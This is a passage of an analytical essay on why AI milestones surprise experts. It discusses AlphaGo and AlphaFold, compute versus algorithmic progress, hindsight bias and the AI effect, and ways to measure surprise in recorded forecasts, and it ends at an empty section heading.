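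Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched after the fact for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. Going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years still seemed to him a very big leap. Christiano answered that his graph of past progress dated from before AlphaGo, and that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points. This defends the trend well, though he chose to apply it when he already knew the result.

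How large a jump looks can also depend on where people start and stop counting. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017, so they took at least 30 years to cross the human range. Brundage had suggested that this range might be quite narrow, since hardware alone could take AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Both can be right, because programs spent most of those 30 years below the level of strong amateurs and then passed professionals within a few years.

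### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

DeepMind also trained one of AlphaGo's networks on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 human games played on an online server. Brundage thought these games might explain part of AlphaGo's success, and that nobody would know how much until DeepMind trained a version entirely by self-play. He said in advance that if such a version succeeded, people should think more highly of the methods.

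AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Grace argues from this result that programs were superhuman by 2017, because AlphaGo Zero would have been stronger than Ke unless the May version could beat him in only a small minority of games.

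AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can reach a superhuman level without human games. But Carey (2018) points out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that it needed many more games in total. It overtook the version that beat Lee after about 2.5 million games of self-play, more than 15 times the number of human games that AlphaGo had learned from. At an hour each, those 2.5 million games would take 285 years to play one after another. Carey put the cost of the computing power at very roughly $10 million, including earlier test runs.

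For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind replaced human data with data it generated with more computing power. It had also improved the method in the two years since AlphaGo beat Fan. AlphaGo Zero's results therefore don't show whether the 2015 program would have beaten Fan without human games, and those games may well have made the win come sooner.

The later program, AlphaGo Zero, is stronger evidence that hardware doesn't explain everything. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018) notes that AlphaGo Zero played better than the version that beat Fan and needed less computing power. This presumably refers to computing power during play, because Carey describes AlphaGo Zero's training as the largest AI experiment up to then. A program that plays better on less hardware must have learned a better way to play, although DeepMind used more computing power to train this one.

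### Was the spending itself a surprise?

Someone who failed to predict AlphaGo might object that Brundage's adjustment removes part of the surprise by definition. A forecaster in 2014 could have known exactly how much stronger Go programs became with more hardware and still not have expected Google to devote a large team and hundreds of processors to a board game. A forecast of a later date would have been wrong whatever the reason for AlphaGo's success.

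This is true, but knowing why AlphaGo won helps with the next forecast. If it won mainly because of a new algorithm, other teams could soon copy it on similar hardware, and forecasters should allow for unexpected algorithms in other fields. If it won mainly because of investment, they should look for other problems where companies have spent little but might suddenly spend a lot. Christiano thought DeepMind could make so much progress because people had previously invested very little in Go, and he expected fewer big jumps in industries that already attracted heavy investment.

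Yudkowsky instead stresses that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance" (quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*). On this view, forecasters may know all the ingredients of a program and still fail to foresee what the combination will do. Christiano's calculation supports this view more for AlphaGo Zero than for the program that beat Fan.

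Forecasts based on spending also have to consider how long it can keep growing. Carey wrote in 2018 that the computing power behind the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months. If this continued, the cost of an experiment would rise from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $200 billion, about 1% of the US economy, within five or six years. He concluded that the trend could last at most another three and a half to ten years. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate future spending, and many later underestimated spending on language models.

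A good algorithm also can't always be separated from the hardware it runs on, because some algorithms help only when there is a lot of computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small experiment but four times as efficient in one that is 100,000 times larger. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured.

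AlphaGo was barely ahead of Crazy Stone on one GPU and far ahead on 280. If Crazy Stone would have gained much less from a cluster, then AlphaGo's method was better partly because it could use the extra hardware. Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster to test this. Without that test, comparing the programs on the smallest hardware may understate how much AlphaGo's method contributed.

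### Applying the adjustment in 2026

For recent language models, better algorithms seem to explain more of the progress than larger training runs do. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models available, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. That is at most about 600 times as many as AlphaGo Zero took, by the figure Carey used.

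Brundage's method would compare old and new models trained with the same amount of computing power. If Kaplan is right, the new models would still be much better, and bigger computers would not explain most of their progress. But an upper limit that covers only "most" models is not enough to work out the exact share. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that limit.

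If progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs, only the richest companies can keep up, and governments can watch for large computer clusters. backslashN worried that Anthropic's figures undermine plans that rely on such monitoring, because developers with less hardware might build dangerous systems once they have good enough algorithms.

But companies also need computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and most of those tests do not count towards the training of the final model. Brundage had noted in *Modeling Progress in AI* that better hardware speeds up work on algorithms by allowing more experiments.

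Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows how much accounting for computing power can change a conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli modelled the rate of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. In this model, doubling the labour, whether human or AI, makes progress only about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. He argued that a company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After he accounted for the added computing power, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration fell below 50%.

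## Why does the same result surprise some experts and not others?

Two experts can agree on how much computing power, data and staff went into an AI system and still disagree about whether its success was surprising. They may have expected different things. Psychologists have found that surprise also depends on what else might have happened and on how easily a person can explain the result. Once people know the outcome, they tend to misremember what they expected.

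### What makes an event feel surprising

The simplest account of surprise, that less probable events are more surprising, is incomplete. Any particular set of lottery numbers has a tiny chance of coming up, yet people rarely find the winning numbers surprising. Two experts who gave a result the same probability may therefore not be equally surprised by it.

Karl Teigen and Gideon Keren argued in 2003 that people compare what happened with the outcome they had thought most likely. In one experiment, participants read about Erik, a runner near the end of a 5,000-metre race. Some read that he was in a large group with all the other runners. Others read that he was second, behind a runner who seemed certain to win, and that everyone else was far behind. Participants who read the second version thought Erik was more likely to win, but they also found his victory more surprising.

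Suppose Erik is one of ten runners in a race, each with a 10% chance of winning. His victory is as likely as anyone else's. If he instead has a 20% chance and the leader has an 80% chance, his victory is twice as likely as before, but 60 percentage points less likely than the leader's. Similarly, an expert who has no firm idea when an AI milestone will come should be less surprised by an early date than one who firmly expects a later date, even if both gave the early date the same probability.

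Rainer Reisenzein and his colleagues link surprise to the way people update their beliefs. In their account, people have schemas, which are organised beliefs about how things normally go. When an event conflicts with a schema, people feel surprised and turn their attention to the event. They then look for the cause and, if necessary, change the schema. An expert has more detailed schemas than an outsider, so a result may surprise the expert even when the outsider notices nothing odd.

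Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane proposed in 2015 that the harder an event seems to explain, the more it surprises people. In two experiments, participants read short stories with unexpected endings, some of a familiar kind and some not. Some participants had to explain the ending, while others only answered comprehension questions. Participants rated the unfamiliar endings as more surprising, and those who had explained an ending found it less surprising than the others did.

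Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, also doubt that low probability is enough to make an observation surprising. They argue that an observation is surprising if it undermines the model a person was using and suggests a different cause. This would explain why a lottery draw of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is surprising even though it is as likely as any other, since many people would wonder whether someone had rigged it.

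These accounts can be combined. The psychologist Mark Pezzo distinguishes the surprise people feel when an event violates their expectations from the surprise that remains if they cannot make sense of it. His distinction is useful for AI because experts often hear a system's score before they learn how the system works.

### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good case for comparing these accounts because a specialist wrote about his reactions after each of its two big successes. The program predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold in three dimensions. Every two years, research groups test their programs in a contest called CASP, where they have to predict proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences.

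The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that a program placed correctly. Random predictions get about 20. A score of about 70 usually means the overall shape is accurate, and scores above 90 mean the details are right too.

DeepMind first entered CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, in 2018 and won the category for new kinds of shape by an unusually large margin. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own program, reports in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that at least one researcher there asked him "What just happened?", and that most academics he spoke to felt the same way. He called AlphaFold's result an "anomalous leap". Its improvement was about 1.8 times the average over the previous few contests, while the runner-up's was almost exactly average. He warned that this comparison was rough, because it used only a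 few contests and some sets of proteins are harder than others.

He thought many of his colleagues had gone through the same feelings. At first they were afraid that DeepMind had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight. When they heard how AlphaFold worked, they were relieved that its ideas were close to their own. Then they began to belittle it slightly and attributed its success to the resources of Google's parent company.

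This is roughly what Foster and Keane's account predicts, since the researchers became less impressed when they could explain the result. Earlier programs had mostly predicted which pairs of amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold estimated how likely each pair was to be at various distances, then looked for the shape that best fitted these estimates. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had published a method for predicting distances only a few weeks before the results came out, and some specialists had expected him to win. But AlQuraishi was describing the mood at a conference, and nobody measured how surprised people were before and after the explanation. The researchers may also have played the result down because it hurt their pride.

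AlphaFold's lead came as a shock even though its ideas were familiar, and AlQuraishi blamed secrecy between academic groups. Xu had a better way to predict distances, and the group that came second had a better way to turn predictions into shapes. AlQuraishi thought a program combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups kept their work to themselves until each contest was over. Experts who knew their own work well could therefore still underestimate what the field as a whole could do.

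AlQuraishi also wrote that if progress continued at the new rate, the average score might reach about 85 in four years, and people could then call the problem solved for overall shape. But he saw "no real reason" to believe that the trend would continue without new ideas. He suspected that some people had left the contest too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

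Two years later, DeepMind returned with AlphaFold 2. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) says he heard early on that the company would declare the problem solved. He guessed it had reached a median score of about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his forecast. A few days later he learned the real figure was 92.4. He wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third of its targets.

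How early this was depends on which of his expectations we use. In his 2018 post, he forecast a mean score of about 85 for 2022 if the trend continued. AlphaFold 2's median score in the contest was about seven points higher and came two years earlier, though comparing a median with a mean is slightly loose. He also recalled thinking in 2018 that most scores would not pass 90 until the late 2020s, which would make the result more than five years early, but he acknowledged that he had not put this in the post.

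AlQuraishi looked for reasons to be less impressed and found none. He wondered whether the proteins were easier that year, but the organisers had calculated that they were harder than in the last few contests. He also worried that a high median might hide many bad predictions, but only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70, and there were special reasons for all five. For example, three of the proteins were parts of larger complexes, which the program was not built to handle.

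It was also hard to explain how AlphaFold 2 had done so well. In 2018 DeepMind gave two talks detailed enough for other groups to reproduce its results, but AlQuraishi complained that its 2020 presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". Experts therefore had less help understanding the result, which may be one reason their shock lasted. However, AlphaFold 2's score was also much further from their expectations than the first AlphaFold's had been, so we cannot tell how much the lack of an explanation mattered.

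AlQuraishi later explained his mistake by distinguishing science from engineering. He argued that specialists in engineering know what needs to be done, even if the work is very hard, whereas in science nobody knows the path before someone finds it, and a solution could take a year, a decade or a century. He had believed he had "a pretty good handle on the problem", but it turned out to be easier than he and his colleagues had thought.

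Later accounts can make the surprise look more sudden than it was. The Quanta Magazine feature *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* quotes AlQuraishi as having been "in shock" in 2020. It also states that earlier contests had brought only "baby steps", and that researchers had little reason to think 2020 would be different. Yet they had seen AlphaFold make nearly twice the usual progress in 2018. AlQuraishi had published a forecast of rapid progress based on that result, but the 2020 advance was faster than he expected.

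### Hindsight bias

After the 2020 contest, some people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as proof that he had predicted the result. He answered that he "most certainly had not". They may just have read him carelessly, or they may have shown hindsight bias, the common mistake of thinking that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested for the bias among students in Israel. In the first experiment, the students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and gave each of four other groups a different ending that he said was true. He then asked everyone how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage.

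Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, reporting an outcome raised the probability people gave it. On average, the odds they gave the reported outcome roughly doubled.

In two further experiments, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to set that knowledge aside. They still rated the outcome as more likely than students who had not been told one did, by the amounts shown in the table.

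| What the students had to estimate | Average increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| How likely the outcome had been | 10.8 |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 9.2 |
| What other students had said without knowing the outcome | 8.7 |

Trying to ignore the outcome therefore hardly helped the students. They also changed their minds about which facts had mattered. Those who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats. People could do something similar when they look back at AI results. Xu's paper looked like an obvious sign of what was coming once AlphaFold had won, but beforehand it was one of several promising papers.

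It can be correct to give an event a higher probability after it has happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two red and two blue balls, the chance that the next is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue balls than we had reason to think. Assuming that all mixtures were equally likely at the start, our estimate of the chance of drawing a blue ball should rise to 4/7, or about 57%. But it would be wrong to claim that we would have said 57% before the draw. Similarly, AlQuraishi could conclude in 2020 that predicting protein shapes had been easier than he thought, without claiming to have known it in 2018.

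Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how people remember their own forecasts. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same students to recall their answers. Fischhoff reports that the students remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. Many events the students had thought very unlikely did happen, but they remembered almost no such cases, so by their own recollection they had rarely been surprised.

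Scientific results can also look more predictable in hindsight. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described experiments to participants and told some of them the result of the first trial. Those who were told thought the result more likely to recur than those who had only considered it as a possibility. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment with 608 people and found the same bias, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

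FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments and two failed ones. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Both failed attempts also tested for a link with symptoms of depression, and they may be two reports of the same Brazilian study of 431 people.

The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but usually small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, or a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias varied with people's familiarity with the task and was unusually large for general-knowledge questions. A bias of this size could easily make an expert remember a fairly surprising result as not very surprising. It is less likely to explain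 why someone who had thought a result impossible would claim to have expected it.

Professional knowledge does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Collins describes a test by Dawson and colleagues (1988) at eight hospital conferences, where a doctor works through a difficult case in front of an audience before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Half the audience rated the likelihood of five possible diagnoses before hearing the answer, and the other half did so afterwards. Doctors who already knew the answer generally rated the correct diagnosis as more likely than those who didn't. Audiences at such conferences often criticise the presenter for missing something "obvious", and so learn less from the case.

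Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning. In a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people estimated some quantities and then learned the true values of other things of the same kind. Their memories of their first estimates moved closer to the true values, even though nobody had told them those values. Their estimates for new items also improved. If this happens with AI, experts who learn from one result may also misremember what they had expected of similar systems.

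### Does a bigger surprise weaken the bias?

Psychologists disagree about how hindsight bias changes when an outcome is very surprising. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an unlikely outcome had happened changed the odds they gave it more than telling them that a likely one had. This suggests that the bias is strongest for the most surprising outcomes. But people gave even the least likely outcome a probability of 6.3%, so the experiment did not test anything they thought almost impossible.

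Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky argued in 1997 that a big enough surprise reverses hindsight bias. People then think they could never have expected the outcome, and may rate it as less foreseeable than it was. Pezzo's account could explain both findings. A surprising event comes to seem predictable if people can make sense of it. Otherwise they stay surprised, and the bias is weak or absent.

This affects how we read AlQuraishi's recollection that he had not expected scores above 90 until the late 2020s. Ordinary hindsight bias would have made him remember a date closer to 2020, so his real expectation may have been later. But if extreme surprise reverses the bias, he may have expected such scores sooner than he remembers. Only a forecast he wrote down in 2018 could show which is right.

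### What helps

Warning people about hindsight bias has no noticeable effect. Asking them how things could have turned out differently works better, and it reduced the bias in Slovic and Fischhoff's study. An expert judging AlphaFold 2 could imagine that scores had stalled at 70 and then explain why. One possible reason, already in AlQuraishi's 2018 post, is that researchers were not finding new protein structures at an increasing rate, so programs would not have much more data to learn from. An expert who finds this convincing should be slower to call AlphaFold 2's success inevitable. Researchers have tested the method on other scientific results, but apparently not on AI milestones.

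People often recommend writing predictions down, and scientists can do this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their questions and planned analysis before they see the results. But Rubin reports that Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings had been, and that their answers had almost no relation to whether they had preregistered the study (the correlation was −0.01). This suggests that a written plan may not change how predictable a result feels afterwards, though the survey was not an experiment and researchers who preregister may differ from others in other ways. A written plan does let other people check what the researcher expected.

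### Why AI experts disagree

At least six things may affect how surprised an expert is by an AI result. Nobody appears to have tested any of them in an experiment on judgements about AI, so the evidence comes from individual cases or from experiments on other topics.

| Factor | Likely effect on surprise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Less surprise when the result becomes public | Inferred from cases |
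| Knowing the method | Less, because the result is easier to explain | Tested on short stories, inferred for AI |
| Closeness to the task | More or less, depending on the expert's assumptions | Inferred from cases |
| Attention to trends | Less, if the trend continues | Inferred from cases |
| Public commitment to a view | More or less, whichever suits the earlier view | Inferred |
| An interest in how the result looks | More or less, whichever suits the speaker | Inferred |

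People inside a laboratory may see a program improve over months, while outsiders see one large jump. Insiders can also be surprised, but at a different time. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind began with more complicated ways of folding a protein and discovered halfway through the 2018 contest that a simple one was enough. Outsiders with partial information may still be surprised. AlQuraishi knew in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare victory, but his guess at its score was still 12 points too low.

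Working closely on a task can help experts judge a result, but it can also mislead them. Specialists knew how hard it was to raise a protein score from 80 to 92, a difference that would mean little to most other people. After the 2020 contest, AlQuraishi found researchers in his own field almost unanimous about the importance of AlphaFold 2, and saw more mixed reactions on Twitter from people in more distant fields. But specialists may also share assumptions that turn out to be wrong. AlQuraishi admitted that in 2018 he might have said such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics of the molecule.

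Following a trend helps an expert expect progress, but the expert may still underestimate it. Protein prediction had hardly improved for about ten years before it advanced at the contests of 2014 and 2016. AlQuraishi calculated that the improvement between those two contests was about as large as the one DeepMind made in 2018, but it produced few if any headlines. Someone who followed the field through the news would have thought that progress began with AlphaFold. A specialist who had followed every contest would have been less surprised in 2018, but would still have been surprised in 2020.

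Experts who have publicly defended a view have a reason to interpret new results in its favour. Someone who has long predicted sudden jumps may emphasise how unexpected a result was, while someone who has predicted steady progress may look for a trend that it fits. This could have influenced both sides of the debate over AlphaGo, but both sides also gave arguments, which we can check whatever their motives were. AlQuraishi is an exception, because he turned down credit for a correct prediction.

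Money and reputation can also influence what people say. DeepMind benefited when its results looked important, and academics had reasons to play them down. AlQuraishi's account of colleagues belittling the first AlphaFold fits this. But in 2020, the researchers whose work AlphaFold 2 had made partly obsolete were the ones who agreed most about its importance, although self-interest alone would have led them to dismiss it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also concluded that hindsight bias probably comes more from the way people think than from a wish to look good.

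### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people sometimes decide that the task never needed much intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

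Hindsight bias changes what people think they expected, while the AI effect changes how much intelligence they think a task needs. Hofstadter was not showing hindsight bias, because he did not claim to have expected Deep Blue and openly said that he had changed his mind about chess. Someone who says "I always knew computers would predict protein shapes" may be showing hindsight bias, but someone who calls the task "only pattern matching" may be showing the AI effect, and could still admit to having been astonished.

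Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotes and quotations like these. Such evidence shows that people change their minds, but not that they are wrong to do so. Hofstadter had a good reason to revise his view, since Deep Blue could do little besides play chess. To test for bias, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after a milestone how much intelligence the task requires. They would also have to ask about a similar task that machines still could not do, and compare the answers.

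The closest experimental evidence is a 2023 study by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, in which people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This suggests that people move the boundary between humans and machines when machines improve. But the participants were judging what makes us human, and might not have changed their minds about how much intelligence any particular task needs.

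The argument over whether AlphaFold 2 had "solved" protein structure prediction is different from the AI effect, though the two are easy to confuse. AlQuraishi thought that it had, for single protein chains without complications, although the program could not handle every special case. He argued that people who demanded every special case could never call such a problem solved. Those critics could still believe that predicting protein shapes was hard and that AlphaFold 2's score was unexpected.

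## How can surprise be measured?

Experts can misremember what they expected, so any measure of surprise has to start from a recorded forecast. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures from research on the brain and finds no consensus on which to use. In one of its examples, someone expects a warm, sunny morning but opens the curtains to find snow. They might be surprised because their prediction was wrong, or because they now have less reason to trust weather forecasts.

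Four measures suit AI milestones, because forecasters often record the figures needed to calculate them.

| Measure | Formula | What someone must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened | A probability |
| Percentile | The probability given to the actual result or a lower one | Probabilities for the whole range of results |
| Date error | Median date minus actual date | A date |
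| Forecast movement | Odds after the news divided by odds before it | A group's forecasts before and after |

### Surprisal

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of one half, as with heads on a fair coin, its surprisal is one bit. Each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The surprisal is log₂(1/0.023), or about 5.4 bits, for the superforecasters and log₂(1/0.086), or about 3.5 bits, for the experts. The superforecasters should have been slightly more surprised than someone who tosses five heads in a row.

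Metaculus grades its users with a log score, which its *Scores FAQ* describes as the natural logarithm of *p*. This is surprisal with the sign reversed and a different unit. The score penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. An event that someone had called impossible would have infinite surprisal, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits surprisal to about ten bits.

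A high surprisal doesn't mean that anyone has learned much. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that the measure doesn't distinguish how improbable an observation was from how much knowledge it brings. A one-in-a-million lottery draw has about 20 bits of surprisal but teaches us nothing about the lottery.

Surprisal also depends on how finely we divide the possible results. If a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over 1,000 possible benchmark scores, every score has a surprisal of about ten bits, including the one in the middle. The measure therefore works best for events that either happen or don't.

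### Percentile

For a forecast of a number, such as a benchmark score, a better measure of surprise is the result's percentile in the forecaster's probability distribution. The percentile also shows the direction of the surprise, since a result at the 98th percentile is surprisingly high and one at the 2nd is surprisingly low.

In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, forecast the best AI scores on two benchmarks for the end of June 2023. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Progress was slightly slower than his median forecast on MATH and somewhat faster on MMLU, but neither result was surprising.

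If a forecaster is calibrated, the results of many questions will be spread evenly over the percentiles of their forecasts, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied this test to 69 resolved questions and found no sign of bias overall. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers, and these errors cancelled each other out.

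Forecasters often give an 80% interval, which usually runs from their 10th percentile to their 90th. A calibrated forecaster expects one result in five to fall outside it. With ten questions, that means two misses, typically one above the interval and one below. If the questions are independent, four or more misses in ten would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and five or more about 3%.

Some participants in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 gave 80% intervals for seven quantities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the share of these intervals that contained the true value. The share ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for a programming benchmark. The average was about 77%, so as a group these forecasters were only slightly overconfident.

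The percentile's main weakness is that it depends on how wide the forecast was. Someone who considers almost any score possible will rarely be surprised, however little they know. Forecasts can also be too narrow for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's beliefs. Hypermind, another forecasting site, limited how widely its users could spread their probability. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, a participant gave a 40% chance that the 2022 MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without this limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result, which was far above his forecast, would still have fallen outside his interval.

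### Years early or late

The date error needs the least information of the four measures, and it is the only one we can apply to a remark like Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" for Go. Unlike the size of a discontinuity, it depends on what someone forecast.

The gap between the predicted and actual dates doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of April 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from October 2026 to April 2038. If such a system had arrived in early 2027, it would have been about three years earlier than the median but still within that range. The same arrival date should have been much more surprising to someone who had been almost certain of April 2030.

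The error also depends on which forecast we use. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional player of the video game StarCraft on 24 January 2019. Before the contest began, Metaculus users expected such a win to take another 18 months, but by the time it happened they expected to wait only six. If a predicted event has not happened yet, we know only that the error is at least as long as the delay so far.

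### How far a forecast moves

A group surprised by news should change its forecasts, so the size of the change can measure surprise. The economics paper *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2025) defines surprise as the distance between what people believe now and what they believed a moment ago. It applies the idea to mystery novels and casinos, among other things.

We can measure how much a forecast changed by comparing the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), before and after. Metaculus users' estimate of the probability that a program would beat a professional Go player in 2016 rose from about 20% to 90%, so the odds went from 0.25 to 9, a 36-fold increase.

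Forecasts also move for other reasons. Between February and October 2025, the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from April 2030 to October 2033 (Barnett 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). Progress may have disappointed people, but the number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,800, and the newcomers may have been more sceptical.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test for forecasts that move too much. It adds up the squared changes in a probability and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. A forecast of 20% starts with an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which falls to zero once the answer is known. Over many such questions, the total for each question should average 0.16. If the average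 is much higher, the forecasters are probably reacting to noise.

### A Metaculus question about surprise

Metaculus users can also forecast whether they will be surprised. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, a user named Tamay defined a surprise as a sharp jump in the site's own forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The jump is in a probability, not a predicted date.

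The exact terms appear in *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a copy of the question on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The answer is yes if the odds of "human-machine intelligence parity" at least triple within any two-month period. A rise in probability from 60% to 81.8%, or from 90% to 96.4%, would be enough. Both the community's median forecast and Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, have to rise this much.

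Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* defines parity as passing an exam. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students.

In December 2024, the 526 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that the odds would triple. A copy of the question on Manifold was at 76% in December 2025. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for expecting a large discontinuity in AI progress. These views are compatible because forecasts can jump while progress is steady, for example if forecasters ignore the trend and then suddenly notice it.

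The definition has become less useful as the forecast has risen. By November 2025, forecasters on *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) gave parity a 96% chance. Those odds, 24 to 1, would only have to reach 72 to 1, or 98.6%, to meet the definition. If a machine passed the exam, the forecast would probably go even higher, and this would count as a surprise under Tamay's question, even though forecasters had thought it 96% likely and its surprisal would be just 0.06 bits.

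The forecast odds also have many chances to triple, because the question about parity stays open until 2035 and a brief rise would be enough. Bad news for AI cannot count, however far it lowers the odds.

### The Brier score

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters usually average it over many questions, and lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

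The Brier score is a poor measure of how surprising a single event was, because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. For the Olympiad result, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84. A forecast of 0.1% would score 0.998, although that probability is 23 times smaller than the superforecasters'.

A bad score on one question also doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Someone who correctly judges an event to be 70% likely will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. When Metaculus staff scored 64 resolved questions on AI, the community's forecasts averaged 0.207. Critics had called the community's performance close to chance, but the staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on the same questions nearly a quarter of the time.

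Forecasts can score well on average and still be biased. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found that forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions had a Brier score of 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 expected if the forecasters were calibrated. But the median probabilities for the 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a certain date add up to 17 or 18 developments, and only 11 occurred. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, the chance of so few was about 2.5%.

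### Counting surprises in practice

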